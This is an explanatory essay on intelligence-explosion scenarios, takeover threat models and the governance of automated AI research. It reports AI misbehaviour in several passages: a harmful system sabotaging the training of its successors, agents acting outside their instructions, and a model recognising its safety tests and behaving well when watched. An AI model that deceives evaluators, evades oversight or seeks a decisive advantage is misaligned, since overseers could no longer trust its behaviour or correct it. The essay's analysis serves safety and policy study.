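All these agents also compete for the same machines. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of Codex, its coding agent, grew. OpenAI expects compute and the tasks that prove hardest to automate to become more important limits as AI removes others. By November its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

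AI companies need the same chips for research and for serving customers. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, which would be a strong reason to keep the best models for internal use. But ten interviewees pointed out that companies also need to sell access to their models to satisfy investors and pay for more chips.

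All this is far from a brain in a jar that makes itself smarter. But the dependence on employees may be the easiest to remove, because a company whose staff are slowing it down can let AI review the code as well. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". Companies that did so would still have to wait for chips.

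## How do the dangers differ between the two pictures?

People who imagine a single mind getting far ahead of the rest worry about what that mind or its owner might do, while those who think intelligence grows collectively worry more about how huge numbers of AI systems, companies and governments will affect one another. Automated research at a few AI companies carries some of both dangers, and many current policy proposals concern those companies.

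### One system far ahead

If one system suddenly improved while its rivals did not, it could gain what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. The system might use this lead for its own goals, or its owner might use it. Outsiders would have little warning. In the scenario of *Foom & Doom 1*, superintelligence arrives before anyone has put the new kind of AI to much use, so people would have few small accidents to learn from.

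Precautions would then have to focus on the first such system. Its makers would need to give it safe goals before running it, or contain it, as Chalmers hoped to do with his simulated world. Rules for later systems would come too late if the first had already taken over.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that many people who expect superintelligence hold an "all or nothing" view, in which everything depends on alignment, or making an AI's goals match what people want. On this view, humanity permanently loses control if alignment fails, but if it succeeds, the aligned AI solves the remaining problems.

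William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the paper, reject this view. An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could help the owner seize power, so alignment alone would not prevent a human takeover. They also argue that people can't leave every other problem to a future superintelligence, because some problems will arise, and some chances to act will pass, before it exists. For example, countries might agree to ban a weapon while none of them has it, but refuse once one of them does.

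### Roles and checks for many systems

In the collective picture, each system may be harmless by itself. Two firms' trading programs could learn to keep prices high together even though neither firm asked for it, and testing either program alone might reveal nothing wrong.

An essay from RAND, an American research institute, argues that a "distributed superintelligence is already here", made up of millions of models and agents that can together do things no single model can. This is a loose use of "superintelligence", since by the same standard the world economy was superintelligent long before AI. But the essay is still right that rules written for a handful of leading companies will miss much of what people do with AI, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

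Evans and colleagues propose a remedy they call "institutional alignment". Developers now align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that the method can work for billions of agents. Human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. AI agents would have similar roles, and the system would depend on whether each agent could carry out its role properly.

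Some of those roles would involve checking other AI systems. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. People would fill some of the roles too. Evans and colleagues borrow the principle from the founders of the United States, who wanted each branch of government to restrain the others. Without AI systems in these roles, they think, a financial regulator would have to send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion among AI traders.

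They complain that the single-mind picture "leads to policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". That is a reasonable objection to devoting all our effort to containing one imagined machine. It is a weaker reason to ignore the possibility, because a small chance of a permanent disaster can justify some expense. Many of the policies governments are now considering also don't assume a lone mind.

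### Automated research inside a few companies

Chan and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't fully fit either picture. In their scenario, millions of AI systems may do the research, but they all work for a few companies, and outsiders can't see most of what they do.

One risk is that AI abilities grow faster than society can adapt. In computer security, attackers and defenders might keep pace because AI can speed up both. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. The order of advances also matters, because a model that can help make a biological weapon might arrive before developers know how to stop people from misusing it.

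Another risk is that people lose oversight of the research. As they do less of it, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A system with harmful goals could then sabotage the training of its successors so that they shared those goals. Groups of AI agents have already acted together outside their instructions. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

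The remaining risk is to the checks that companies, states and branches of government place on one another. These checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack first. Automation could also make tyranny easier, because a ruler would no longer need many people to cooperate.

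Fist and Khan explain in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* how an ordinary business practice could make this worse. AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. A three-month delay now leaves the public three months behind. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would leave the public behind by two and a half years of progress at today's rate. A company could therefore gain something like the decisive advantage described in the single-mind picture, even if no single mind were responsible for the progress.

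### What governments could do, and what it might cost

Chan and colleagues put visibility first. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how people oversee the systems involved. Outside auditors could test models before a company uses them internally, or work permanently inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

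Governments should also develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. They might limit how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, or prepare to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Some automated research might have to run on networks with no outside connection. Countries would need ways to verify that others were keeping to any agreement, since each has a reason to race ahead.

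The third priority is preparing to adapt. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control, better medical defences against biological attacks, and AI tools that help citizens and the branches of government detect abuses of power. These safeguards can take years to set up, so they would come too late if work began only after an explosion had started.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks. Slowing AI research would delay its benefits, including medical cures. Governments could abuse their new powers, and a badly designed rule might let them hold back every company except one they favour. The risks are also uncertain. AI may become superhuman in mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time, and it may speed up safety research along with everything else.

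The case for reporting is stronger than the case for restrictions, because reporting is a small burden and would help show whether restrictions were necessary. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a similarly cautious request from July 2026, in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

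### Are many systems safer than one?

A group of AIs might be able to take over even if no single mind is in charge. Yudkowsky argues in his reply to Chollet for MIRI that a hundred agents acting coherently have the same effects as one. Ten thousand copies of a model that worked towards the same harmful goal would be as dangerous as one mind with the same abilities, and harder to contain if they were running in many places.

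This also affects the courtroom that Evans and colleagues describe. If the judge, the attorneys and the jury were all copies of one model, a flaw in that model would affect all of them. Extra auditors, like extra researchers, add little if they all make the same mistakes. The protection comes from differences in training, ownership and information, and having many agents doesn't guarantee any of these.

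The auditors also need to be capable enough to understand the system they are auditing, and an AI two years behind it might not be. Evans and colleagues' checks would therefore work best if abilities stayed roughly equal across companies and public bodies, but Chan and colleagues fear an explosion would prevent this. Public bodies could use AI to keep up, but only if they had access to sufficiently advanced models.

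Competition among companies gives some protection by making it harder for one of them to dominate, but it also discourages each of them from being careful. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, partly because it could recognise about half of their tests. OpenAI released it anyway. A company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, and OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

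A single developer with no rivals could wait without being overtaken, but nobody would be there to stop it if it chose not to wait. With many developers, one is less likely to seize control, but all of them are more likely to hurry.

### Is a slower explosion safer?

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out the main argument for thinking so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected a gradual takeoff because he thought people can usually build a slightly worse version of a new thing slightly earlier. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and he expected it to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Everyone would then see that something extraordinary was happening before it became catastrophic. Researchers could test systems a little below the human level, governments would have time to react, and nobody would have to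 get everything right in advance.

According to the same article, a gradual takeoff has a drawback. It would happen through the usual channels and be as muddled as most large changes. No single actor would decide the outcome, so none could make it go well. More companies and countries would have time to catch up with the leader, which might preserve checks on power but would also spread dangerous abilities more widely.

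Extra time helps only if people can see what is happening and use the time well. A takeoff could look gradual to the staff of an AI company and sudden to everyone else if the company kept its best models private. Tests also give less useful warnings when models behave well because they detect that they are being tested.

Christiano is a good example of why expecting gradual change needn't be reassuring. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Thezvi is less certain that superintelligence will come so soon, but knows of no plan that would probably make it go well if it arrived in 2027.

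Slower progress is probably safer, all else being equal, mainly because factories, hospitals and legislatures can't speed up as easily as software can.

### Smith's case for changing the subject

The economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, in November 2026 that people spend too much effort debating whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He thinks that if one is possible, it will happen. In his view, halving the rate of AI progress would only delay it, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt could prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also doesn't expect alignment research to help, because an explosion would immediately outpace human researchers.

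He also doubts that an explosion would be much more dangerous than current progress. In about three years, AI went from struggling with addition to solving problems that the world's mathematicians had failed to solve, and nobody calls this an explosion. Even steady progress could have sudden effects, because firms tend to adopt a new technology once it pays for itself, as they did with electricity, and productivity in that area then rises quickly for a while.

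Smith is right that steady progress can be dangerous, but this weakens his case against slowing down. He accepts that if AI progress were steady, a slowdown might give alignment research time to catch up. If steady progress is nearly as dangerous as an explosion, a slowdown could be worthwhile whether or not an explosion is coming.

His calculation also assumes that the slowdown happens before the explosion and has no effect after that. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would have most of its effect during the explosion. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, the last four of the nine doublings in software quality together take only about three months. If a rule allowed no more than one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting pace, those four would take 18 months. People would gain the extra time when the systems were most capable and there was most to check.

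Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a company can improve its software without outsiders noticing. In an August post on the same blog, Fist and Khan had recommended starting with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Governments could then develop the means to slow AI research without yet having to decide whether to use them.
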